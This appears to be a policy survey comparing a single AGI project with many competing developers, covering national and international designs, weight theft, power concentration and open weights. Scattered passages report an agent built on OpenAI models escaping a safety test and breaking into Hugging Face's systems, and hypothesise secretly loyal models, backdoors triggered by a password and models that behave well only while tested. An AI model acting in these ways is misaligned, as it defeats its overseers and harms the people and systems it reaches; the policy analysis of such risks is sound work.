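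Few people can judge how dangerous a frontier model is, and even fewer can also audit an organization. One project could employ many of them to work on the same model, instead of spreading them across companies that keep some findings secret. It would also have only one set of model weights to guard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A government could more easily give its best protection to one site than to five.

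A single project would also be easier to inspect and stop. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a system may gain dangerous abilities rapidly during training. They argue that somebody has to watch the training and be able to abort it, which they think requires a single facility and a ban on similar work elsewhere.

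Who owns the project also matters. A company formed by merging all the developers would still ignore most of the harm it might do to the public, as the previous section explained. A government has more reason to count harm to its own citizens, and an international body has some reason to count harm to the citizens of every member.

### Four designs

| Design | Rivals it would remove | Rivals it would leave |
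|---|---|---|
| National project | Domestic companies | Foreign projects |
| International laboratory with a ban on others | Developers in member countries | Non-members and anyone who evades the ban |
| Merger near the goal | Companies that agree to join | All the others |
| Private laboratory insulated from the market | None | All of them |

#### A national project

The best-known proposal came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI before China. Such a project would end the race between American companies, but its founders might push it to move faster than any of those companies.

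Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that instead of nationalizing the companies, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept defense contracts. The government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere by taking the necessary computing power for its own project. Lawyers and policy experts dispute whether it could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

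#### An international laboratory

People often call the international version a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together. CERN's members don't forbid others from building colliders, but under the MAGIC proposal, countries would sign a treaty making one laboratory the only place allowed to develop advanced AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues would enforce the ban by limiting computing power. They suggest prohibiting any training run outside MAGIC above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the level at which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs. Cloud providers would block larger runs, and members would restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms can do more with less computing power. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs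 MAGIC with a global cap on computing power, so that the laboratory could study dangerous systems without being in a race itself.

MAGIC would first try to match existing models, at about the level of GPT-4, with designs that its researchers could prove safe. It would slowly build more capable models only after that succeeded, and if the proofs failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its early products would be narrow tools for scientific fields such as medicine, and it would share them with all members.

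Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that safer designs may be less capable, and that there is little evidence yet that the designs they hope for will work. They also recognize that a method that achieved the same ability with a smaller network would be dangerous if it leaked, because somebody could apply it to a very large one. They don't discuss whether anyone could persuade governments to accept the plan.

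Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, tentatively favours a less sweeping plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global satellite communications system. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explains that a commercial organization is a closer parallel than a weapons program or a physics laboratory because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. A small group of democracies would found the project and hold votes based on their investment. According to *Forethought series*, an overview of the proposal, the United States would make the day-to-day decisions and other members would have limited influence. This makes the plan easier for the United States to accept but leaves it with more power.

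#### A merger near the goal

Companies could also compete at first and combine before the most dangerous stage. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 Charter, saying it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

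It is unclear whether the promise still holds. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside (Desmarais 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). OpenAI instead says there that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the original clause included.

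Even a company that meant to keep the promise would find it hard to apply. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and whether that rival had reached the trigger. When two leading companies are only weeks apart, each can think the other ought to join it. A binding version would need somebody else to make these judgments and some reward for the company that gave up the race.

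#### A laboratory insulated from the market

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is trying to escape competitive pressure without removing any competitors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying that SSI's first product would be a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. He said this would leave it "fully insulated" from outside pressures.

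By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked avoiding difficult market trade-offs, but he said the work might take a long time. He had also come to think it more important for people to see powerful AI before it became overwhelming, because even most researchers find future systems hard to imagine. Patel added that airplanes and software became safer largely because engineers corrected failures that appeared in use. Sutskever replied that even the direct route would include a gradual release.

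SSI still depends on investors and staff whom its competitors also want. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and hired Gross after SSI refused. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) announced that SSI would get about ten times as much computing power and repeated the promise of "one goal and one product". A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an estimate that some investors were pressing for progress toward a product. An investor had predicted an August launch, but by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026).

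So far SSI has kept its promise not to sell anything along the way. Because it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell how much of its effort goes into safety or whether its methods work. Its caution also does little to make other companies' systems safer. Sutskever told Patel that he expects several developers to build superintelligence at roughly the same time, and that he would like some agreement to limit the most powerful systems.

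### Racing at home and abroad

The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It examines how merging the Western projects would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging would do more harm than good, but stress that they are very uncertain.

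A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be modest. Regulation might also slow companies down without a merger. Rivals also have some reasons to be careful. They can look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products if customers can recognize them.

Teams inside one project might also race each other for chips, promotions and credit. The head of a project has more control over this than anyone has over competing companies, and can reward teams for finding problems as well as for making progress. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organization's incentives to favour staff with more relaxed views of the risk, and therefore wants any technical employee to be able to halt a training run, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line. Longer pauses would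 need approval from more senior staff, so that a saboteur or an overcautious employee could not block the work for long.

The effect on a foreign rival is harder to predict. Suppose the leading American company would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and the leading Chinese one in 31. If one project pooled the American companies' chips and got there in 18 months, the American lead would grow from seven months to 13, and the project could stop for a year without China overtaking it. But if China then pooled its own chips and got there in 25 months, the lead would be seven months again, and both countries would have had six months less to prepare.

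Forethought adds that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project, and that China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. But China may not have enough chips to respond. A secretive project would also give Chinese developers less to copy, which might lengthen the American project's lead.

The race models give another reason to worry about a national project. In Polborn's model, a single developer is safest, but two can be more dangerous than many. A national project that merged the American companies could provoke China to merge its own, leaving two developers.

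Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing for AGI could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. War becomes more likely because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength. A government might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or block its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear alone could make a state quicker to strike in a crisis. They see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash program might start a race with China.

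Supporters can answer that an international project would include the rival. This works for MAGIC if China joins, but much less well for a project founded by democracies alone. For a national project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate laboratory to develop ways of checking that countries are keeping to an agreement. Those methods would give the United States and China some way to stop together if both concluded that going further was too dangerous. The national project's leaders would also have to remain willing to give up the race.

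### Guarding one set of weights

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and probably more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and harder than they would have attacked any one company. Forethought notes that a very large project could be harder to defend than several smaller ones, because every additional employee and building gives a thief another way in.

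Whether a single project is safer from theft than several companies depends on how hard attackers try and how well each developer is protected. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41% (1-0.9^5). A single project would be safer even if attackers tried so much harder that its chance rose to 30%. But governments can protect separate companies too, or require them to protect themselves. If that lowered each company's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would be only 14%, and a single project with a 30% chance would be less safe.

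Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether concentration would raise or lower the risk of theft by China, which has the skill and motive to attack a single project. They are more confident that it would reduce the risk of theft by less capable groups, such as criminals or terrorists. Whether this justifies a merger depends partly on how much harm these groups could do with a stolen model.

Hausenloy and colleagues would disconnect MAGIC from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups and monitor their private lives. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible, since it kept its purpose hidden even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the project kept its secrets from the public much better than from the Soviet Union, which got information about the bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project.

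### Unchecked power

Forethought opposes a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. With no Western competitor, the project would control more resources than any company does now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. It would face less pressure to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have less access to them. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project much more easily than five.

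Forethought worries that these changes would make a coup easier. A small group could keep the most advanced systems to itself, or train them to be secretly loyal to one person. Rival companies might notice such a loyalty in a competitor's model, but a single project would have fewer independent experts looking for it. Hadshar and Davidson think that even without a coup, people are less likely to explore different ideas about how to live when few of them hold power.

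Supporters can reply that a handful of companies already hold a lot of power, and that a government project could have stricter rules than those companies do. The rules could require it to publish its risk assessments, for example, and forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company with competitors has to sell access to its systems to survive, but a single project would sell access only because a policy required it, and it might ignore the policy once it was powerful enough.

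Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in April 2026, when he compared AGI to the "ring of power" from *The Lord of the Rings*. Desmarais reports that Altman said the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. Altman has a commercial interest in this answer, since his company sells the technology. Wider access to AI products doesn't by itself give the public a say in what model developers train next, or when.

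#### How the risks compare

The choice depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Even if having only one project halved this risk, it would lower it by less than five percentage points. If a permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control of AI, a five-point rise in the chance of dictatorship would cancel the benefit. Gan assumes a 75% risk for an unrestrained race. Halving that would lower it by 37.5 points, which could justify accepting a much greater risk of dictatorship.

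But the benefit may be much smaller. Forethought expects a merger to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, because China would probably speed up and because regulation could curb much of the racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson say they could be wrong if such regulation is unlikely to work, if only a single project can be made secure enough, or if somebody designs a project with reliable limits on its power. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

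MacAskill sees some of the same dangers in an international project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentrated power among the project's risks compared with well-regulated private development. MacAskill still argues for working out a good design in advance, because political leaders might suddenly decide to create such a project.

#### Whether one project is coming anyway

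Some supporters argue that one project will eventually dominate anyway, so it is better to design a good one now. Training may become too expensive for more than one developer, or the first company to automate AI research may get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

Forethought accepts that these pressures exist but doubts that they must lead to a single project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, governments could make it offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms. These remedies would need a government able to control a very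 powerful company, and selling the weights would give thieves more places to steal them from.

### One project for pretraining, many for products

A compromise would centralize only the stage of development that most needs it. A single body would do all frontier pretraining and test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products with them, check the safety of each use and compete for customers.

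The design is meant to address the objection about power by strictly limiting what the pretraining body may do. It could not sell to the public, so it could not charge consumers monopoly prices, or use its models for political lobbying. The companies would need its models, but competition between them would pass the benefits on to everyone else. No other Western organization could increase the computing power used in pretraining, so Western developers would not race each other at that stage.

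The proposal depends heavily on the body respecting its limits. It would still have the strongest models before anyone else, and it would have to train some of them further for its own work, including as agents that do AI research. Such agents are among the most likely sources of a decisive lead, so inspectors would have to monitor how the body used its models internally as well as what it sold.

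The companies might also start a new race after pretraining, by improving the shared model with reinforcement learning. If five companies can each do this without a common limit, one might turn a model that passed the central safety tests into a more dangerous one. The rules would then have to cover large amounts of later training, which would give the companies less freedom and the central body or its regulator more power. Selling access widely would also let foreign developers train their own models on the outputs, shortening the lead that centralization was supposed to protect.

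#### One flaw in every product

If every company builds on the same model, a hidden flaw in it, such as a secret loyalty or a tendency to deceive users, might survive each company's changes and reach all their customers. The harm could then appear in many places at once, with no comparable system from another developer to fall back on.

Having many companies use the model might help somebody notice the flaw, especially if they could examine the weights and publish what they found. The project itself could also pursue several lines of research. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate safety team for each promising approach, and auditors who try to show how the project's methods could fail. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might consist of up to nine coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction, since a single center could slow safety research. They acknowledge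 that having several laboratories would make security and control harder.

Extra reviewers, like separate attempts to solve the safety problem, help most when they make different mistakes. Teams that share an employer and study the same model may struggle to be independent, although separate companies may have the same problem.

### What the institution would need

A project without rivals may still be careless, and some organizations without competitors have had serious accidents, as a later section describes. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to stop the work. The project would need the board's approval before pretraining a model, training it further, using it internally or giving it access to more systems or data. Approval would take more than a simple majority.

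At each of these points, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe enough. The project could not take that step just because nobody had proved it dangerous. A separate group would estimate the risk, so that the people responsible for progress would not also be judging its dangers. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.

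The proposed board would have more power than the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding rules for civilian reactors.

These powers would matter most if the project often had to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and so expects pauses to be necessary. Pausing would be very hard for a project that a government had created to beat China, because its founders would have to accept in advance that the board could stop it even while a rival was catching up.

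The proposal does much less to prevent an abuse of power. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, while the government would decide how to use it. The president could order an immediate halt, and nothing in the board's role would prevent a president from using a technically safe system against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power deserves serious attention but leaves it outside the report's scope.

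A single project would therefore need a second set of limits on the people who control it. Independent experts would need to be able to check its models for secret loyalties, and courts and legislators would need enough information to know when it had broken its rules. These limits would also have to be enforceable once the project was powerful. One possibility is to leave something the project needs under others' control. In an international project, for example, the members that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could withhold supplies if the project broke the treaty. That threat would work only while the project still needed new chips.

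## The view that many independent developers are safer

A single project would need outsiders who understood its models and could stop it if it broke its rules. People who favor having many independent developers think that rivals, customers and researchers already provide some of this oversight, and that removing them would be a mistake. Their arguments concern outside scrutiny, market discipline, dispersed power and gradual adaptation, and each depends on a condition that holds for some dangers but not others.

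The fullest statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people control. They compare two policies. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience prepares society to absorb harm from any source and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, partly because nonproliferation leaves people unprepared if someone steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one.

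### Finding faults

A company without competitors can hide a fault in its model or miss it. Competitors have a reason to look for faults, since finding one may win them customers, and independent researchers can build their reputations by finding one first.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas open weights let many researchers test a model and develop safeguards for it. By 3 August 2026, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research needs. Openness might also slow the race between developers, since in Gan's model, laboratories that immediately published every finding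 would have no lead to compete for.

Supporters often compare open models with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and correct. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes this comparison in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks widely used open-source systems are more secure because many people look for weaknesses and users can easily upgrade to a corrected version.

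The comparison is imperfect. A programmer can read the line of code that causes a bug, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, so researchers mostly have to find its faults by running and probing it. Fixes are also less effective for models. The owner of a web server installs a new version to close a security hole, but an attacker with a model that helps to design a weapon will keep it even if the developer publishes a safer version.

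Scrutiny works best when outsiders can see the fault and the person responsible wants to fix it. Even in open-source software, people miss serious faults. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relied on, went unreported for about two years until researchers disclosed it in 2014. A model that behaved well until somebody typed a secret password would be harder to detect than that flaw. Rival companies have begun testing one another's models, and a later section describes the results.

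### Punishing unsafe products

Customers can abandon an unsafe supplier only if there is another one. When there are several developers, an insurer can compare their accident records and charge the worst one more, and a court can order a company to withdraw a dangerous product without leaving its customers with no alternative. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude that concentration weakens market discipline, so regulators have to set standards for safety and quality instead.

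Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show how the market can reward safety. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety results and has done well commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell a self-driving unit notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the differences in safety helped to cause the differences in success. That is plausible, but these are only a few companies, and Waymo also had an early start and a wealthy owner. Regulators also affected the outcome, since Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence.

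They say the market did much less for safety in social media. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to its cause, but researchers still disagree about which harms these algorithms cause, so a careless social media company suffers less damage to its reputation.

#### Two kinds of failure

Market discipline works only if buyers can judge safety. If a coding assistant deletes the wrong files in one session out of 1,000, a customer whose programmers run 5,000 sessions a month will lose files about five times in the first month. If a competing assistant makes this mistake only once in 10,000 sessions, the customer can find that out fairly quickly and switch. Backups will restore most of the files, and the first assistant's developer will lose revenue until it fixes the fault.

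Suppose that two developers sell equally useful models, but one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and the other a 3% chance. The chance that neither causes one within five years is about 82% (0.99^5 × 0.97^5). Until a catastrophe happens, customers can't use one to tell which developer is more dangerous, and the more dangerous developer's model may be cheaper. If a catastrophe does happen, many of its victims will be people who never bought either model. Switching suppliers won't undo the harm, and the developer responsible may be able to pay for only a fraction of it.

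Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the threat of going out of business is little comfort if a company is so powerful that its failure could bring down civilization too. They see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that large. But a small developer might also lose control of an agent that copied itself and spread. They classify that as a misalignment risk and call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. Their confidence in markets therefore depends partly on a judgment about AI that many people in the field reject.

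### Keeping power dispersed

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument about power in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, when proposals to license frontier models were new. Howard argued that because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, the only sure way to prevent misuse was to restrict full access to it. He predicted that governments and a few large companies would keep that access, gain enormous power over everyone else and become targets for anyone who wanted to seize it.

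Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. He adds that several frontier labs whose models had different values could check one another. He doesn't believe that a single AI could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things.

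Relying on one supplier is risky even if nobody abuses power. In June 2026 a US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could not practically enforce the restriction across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. Access returned on 1 July.

An agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, gives Nvidia's account of the response. Closed AI services could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers and blocked some of their work, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse more than 17,000 actions and help contain the intrusion. Nvidia has an interest in this story because it sells the chips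 that such models run on. A closed provider could also have given the investigators special access, but Hugging Face needed help quickly, and no provider could switch off the open-weight model it used.

#### Attack and defence

Spreading power protects people only if defence keeps pace with attack. Unlike opposing lawyers, attackers and defenders often have different tasks. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that AI could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If everyone had the same AI for biology, attackers could benefit long before defenders did.

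Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders usually have the advantage in computer security, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. They return to this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), with the example of automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense.

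In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence without putting anyone in central control, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. He doesn't assume that defence will keep up by itself. He reported that in all nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolize it.

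Buterin also doubts that a world of many AI developers would stay that way. Ethereum's supporters have tried to stop any single program from running most of the network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but this took coordinated effort.

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance of power. A system that improved its own efficiency might in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. If it started with 1% of the world's computing power, it would then have slightly more effective computing power than everyone else combined, at 100 units to 99. He suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time, or that companies serving individuals might build enough computing power to keep most of it under people's direction, but starting with five developers doesn't guarantee either outcome.

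### Adapting in small steps

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, because nobody else would have a system capable of checking them. Public releases let people learn what a new model can do and adjust their software, habits and laws before a stronger one arrives. Competition encourages these releases, since a company that holds a model back may lose customers to one that doesn't. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 successive models led Epoch AI's index. Assuming the top score rose steadily by 15 points a year, each new leader improved on the last by only about two points on average.

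Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet as evidence that societies can adapt. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing fixes more reliably and paying people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Variety also helped. They note that many worms in the 2000s targeted Microsoft Windows because so many computers ran it, and they fear a similar problem if most AI products depend on one model.

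This kind of learning works only if early harms are small or reversible. Companies recovered from the worms, but people might not recover from an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early. But a model that behaved well only during testing could pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect advances in AI to make it easier both to carry out and to detect.

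Small steps can also come too quickly if developers race, as they do in Gan's model. If many companies were competing, a hospital might see more intermediate models but have much less time to prepare for each one.

### Open weights and their lag

This view doesn't require open weights, since several closed companies can be independent of one another. But publishing a model's weights lets many more companies adapt and sell it without paying for pretraining. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model Meta released in October 2026 as the strongest American open-weight model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that two linked desktop computers can run it. A release like this greatly increases the number of people who can change a model's safeguards. It has less effect on the number who can advance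 the frontier, since training a stronger model still takes far more computing power.

The danger a release adds depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to seven months. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 was 8.6 points behind the leading model in June, or about seven months at the recent rate of progress. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, as equal to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But ChinaTalk still put the gap between Chinese and American models at six to seven months in December, so any catching up was probably partial or brief.

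Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restricting closed models can delay wide access to dangerous capabilities by at most a few months. They accept that the delay may help in the short run, and for some defenders it could help a lot. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in June. A bank that uses the closed model to repair its systems by April will be safe, but a hospital that takes a year will be exposed for seven months. If the defence is a vaccine that takes several years to develop and distribute, the delay makes little difference.

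The lag also only protects people from attackers who can't use the closed model. Shivam notes that Anthropic disclosed a state-linked espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to find vulnerabilities, collect passwords and extract data.

#### Models that nobody can recall

The signatories of the open letter acknowledge that a developer can't recall or control a model once its weights are public, but they argue for strengthening defenders rather than banning open weights. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei agrees that a ban would be a mistake and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

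The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* replies that most people could not build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon from a written explanation alone, because they would also need practical skill, materials, equipment and access to a laboratory. Closed models can provide much of the same written help, and foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does.

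The point about foreign models depends on whether American developers are ahead. If an American developer publishes a model no better than the best Chinese open model, it gives attackers little they couldn't already get. If the American model is six months ahead, attackers may get a dangerous capability six months sooner. Because of the unilateralist's curse, such a release becomes more likely as more developers become able to publish.

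Meta has changed its mind about what to publish. It released its Llama models openly, but *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg had become more cautious because of the risks of superintelligence. Meta then kept the first version of Muse Spark closed. Il Foglio reports that Meta cited security, whereas *Mark Zuckerberg slams centralisation of AI power, challenges OpenAI-Anthropic approach* (The Indian Express) connects the change to Meta's falling behind its competitors. Mint reports that Meta added safety training for Muse Spark Open because others would be able to modify the model. That training may not survive determined attempts to remove it.

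### The least careful developer

Where safety is a weakest-link good, one reckless developer can endanger everyone. Those who favor having many developers answer that society shouldn't rely on developers alone for protection. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous request. Narayanan and Kapoor see such measures as the main hope for preventing misuse, because a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud.

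Supporters of this view also expect regulation to stop companies from competing by cutting safety. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies raced to the bottom when they could leave workers or customers to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended once inspections, liability and safety standards made companies bear more of that cost. On this view, a reckless AI developer is a reason to adopt rules for all developers, and no merger is needed.

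Rules in one country do not bind developers in another. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters less than people fear, because a country that uses AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare non-military AI with nuclear power, which had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race, partly because people living near the plants bore the risks. The argument is strong for a badly designed hospital system, but much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control or that attackers download from abroad.

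### Costs that favour concentration

The market might produce a monopoly even if everyone preferred several developers. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs far more than serving it to another customer. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 to serve to each of a billion users. One company serving them all spends $11 per user. Two companies that each train a model and serve half the users spend $21 per user. Shortages of talent, data and computing power also make it hard for new companies to enter.

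So far the market has supported several companies at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition behind the frontier, but this competition wouldn't give customers a choice of supplier for the most advanced systems or stop the leading developer from gaining a decisive advantage.

They recommend that competition authorities keep the market open to new entrants, and that regulators consider treating leading developers like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and access. They also see a possible benefit in concentration, since a company facing less competition might give safety more weight. The open letter's signatories want governments to give startups more access to computing power and to fund shared datasets and tools. These measures would help many companies build on existing models. Whether the measures could support another frontier developer depends on how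 fast training costs rise.

### Which rules supporters accept

Supporters of many developers disagree about regulation, and some would accept quite strong rules.

| Supporter | Would accept | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, safety rules for particular industries | Licences to build or release powerful models, bans on open weights |
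| Howard | Rules on high-risk uses | Licences and limits on access to models |
| Buterin | Liability and, if that is not enough, an emergency limit on computing power | Control of advanced AI by one group |
| Signatories of the open letter | Protections aimed at demonstrated harms, targeted laws against unlawful copying | Early restrictions on open models |
| Zuckerberg | Early government access to models, controls on dangerous materials, export controls on chips | A fixed review that delays every release |

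Buterin made the most far-reaching proposal in a 2025 follow-up to his essay. He suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if liability rules proved too weak. This is consistent with his opposition to monopoly because it would slow every developer without favoring one.

Zuckerberg is more wary of rules on release timing. In his August essay he argues that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign competitors get ahead. He would instead give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that it could secure critical systems before the models are released. But he concedes that a developer with a lead of more than a few months might be safer taking longer. According to Il Foglio, he used the term "regulatory capture" about a voluntary testing scheme that the White House was preparing. The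 charge that safety rules protect established companies is part of the debate over a shared speed limit.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more favourable to voluntary tests before release, which they think could give defenders useful time. They object most to restrictions based on predicted harms, especially those that burden companies that have not caused the harm or that bypass the normal lawmaking process. They fear that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need ever wider powers and might eventually decide what research people could publish.

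Amodei thinks safety tests should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for less capable ones. There could still be many developers under this rule, though a company whose model could not pass would have to hold it back. Fortune (2026) quotes a more sweeping objection from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development and to favour tools that people can control.

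How much regulation makes sense depends on which view of AI is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging competition and open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore recommend pursuing these policies "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course would do little, however, about model weights that developers had already published.

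## The view that a careful developer should compete at the front

Some people who worry about AI build it anyway, hoping to change how their rivals behave. Anthropic calls its version of this strategy a race to the top. In this strategy, the company stays near the frontier, adopts a safer practice and still succeeds. Rivals then copy the practice because recruits, customers, journalists and legislators have begun to ask for it.

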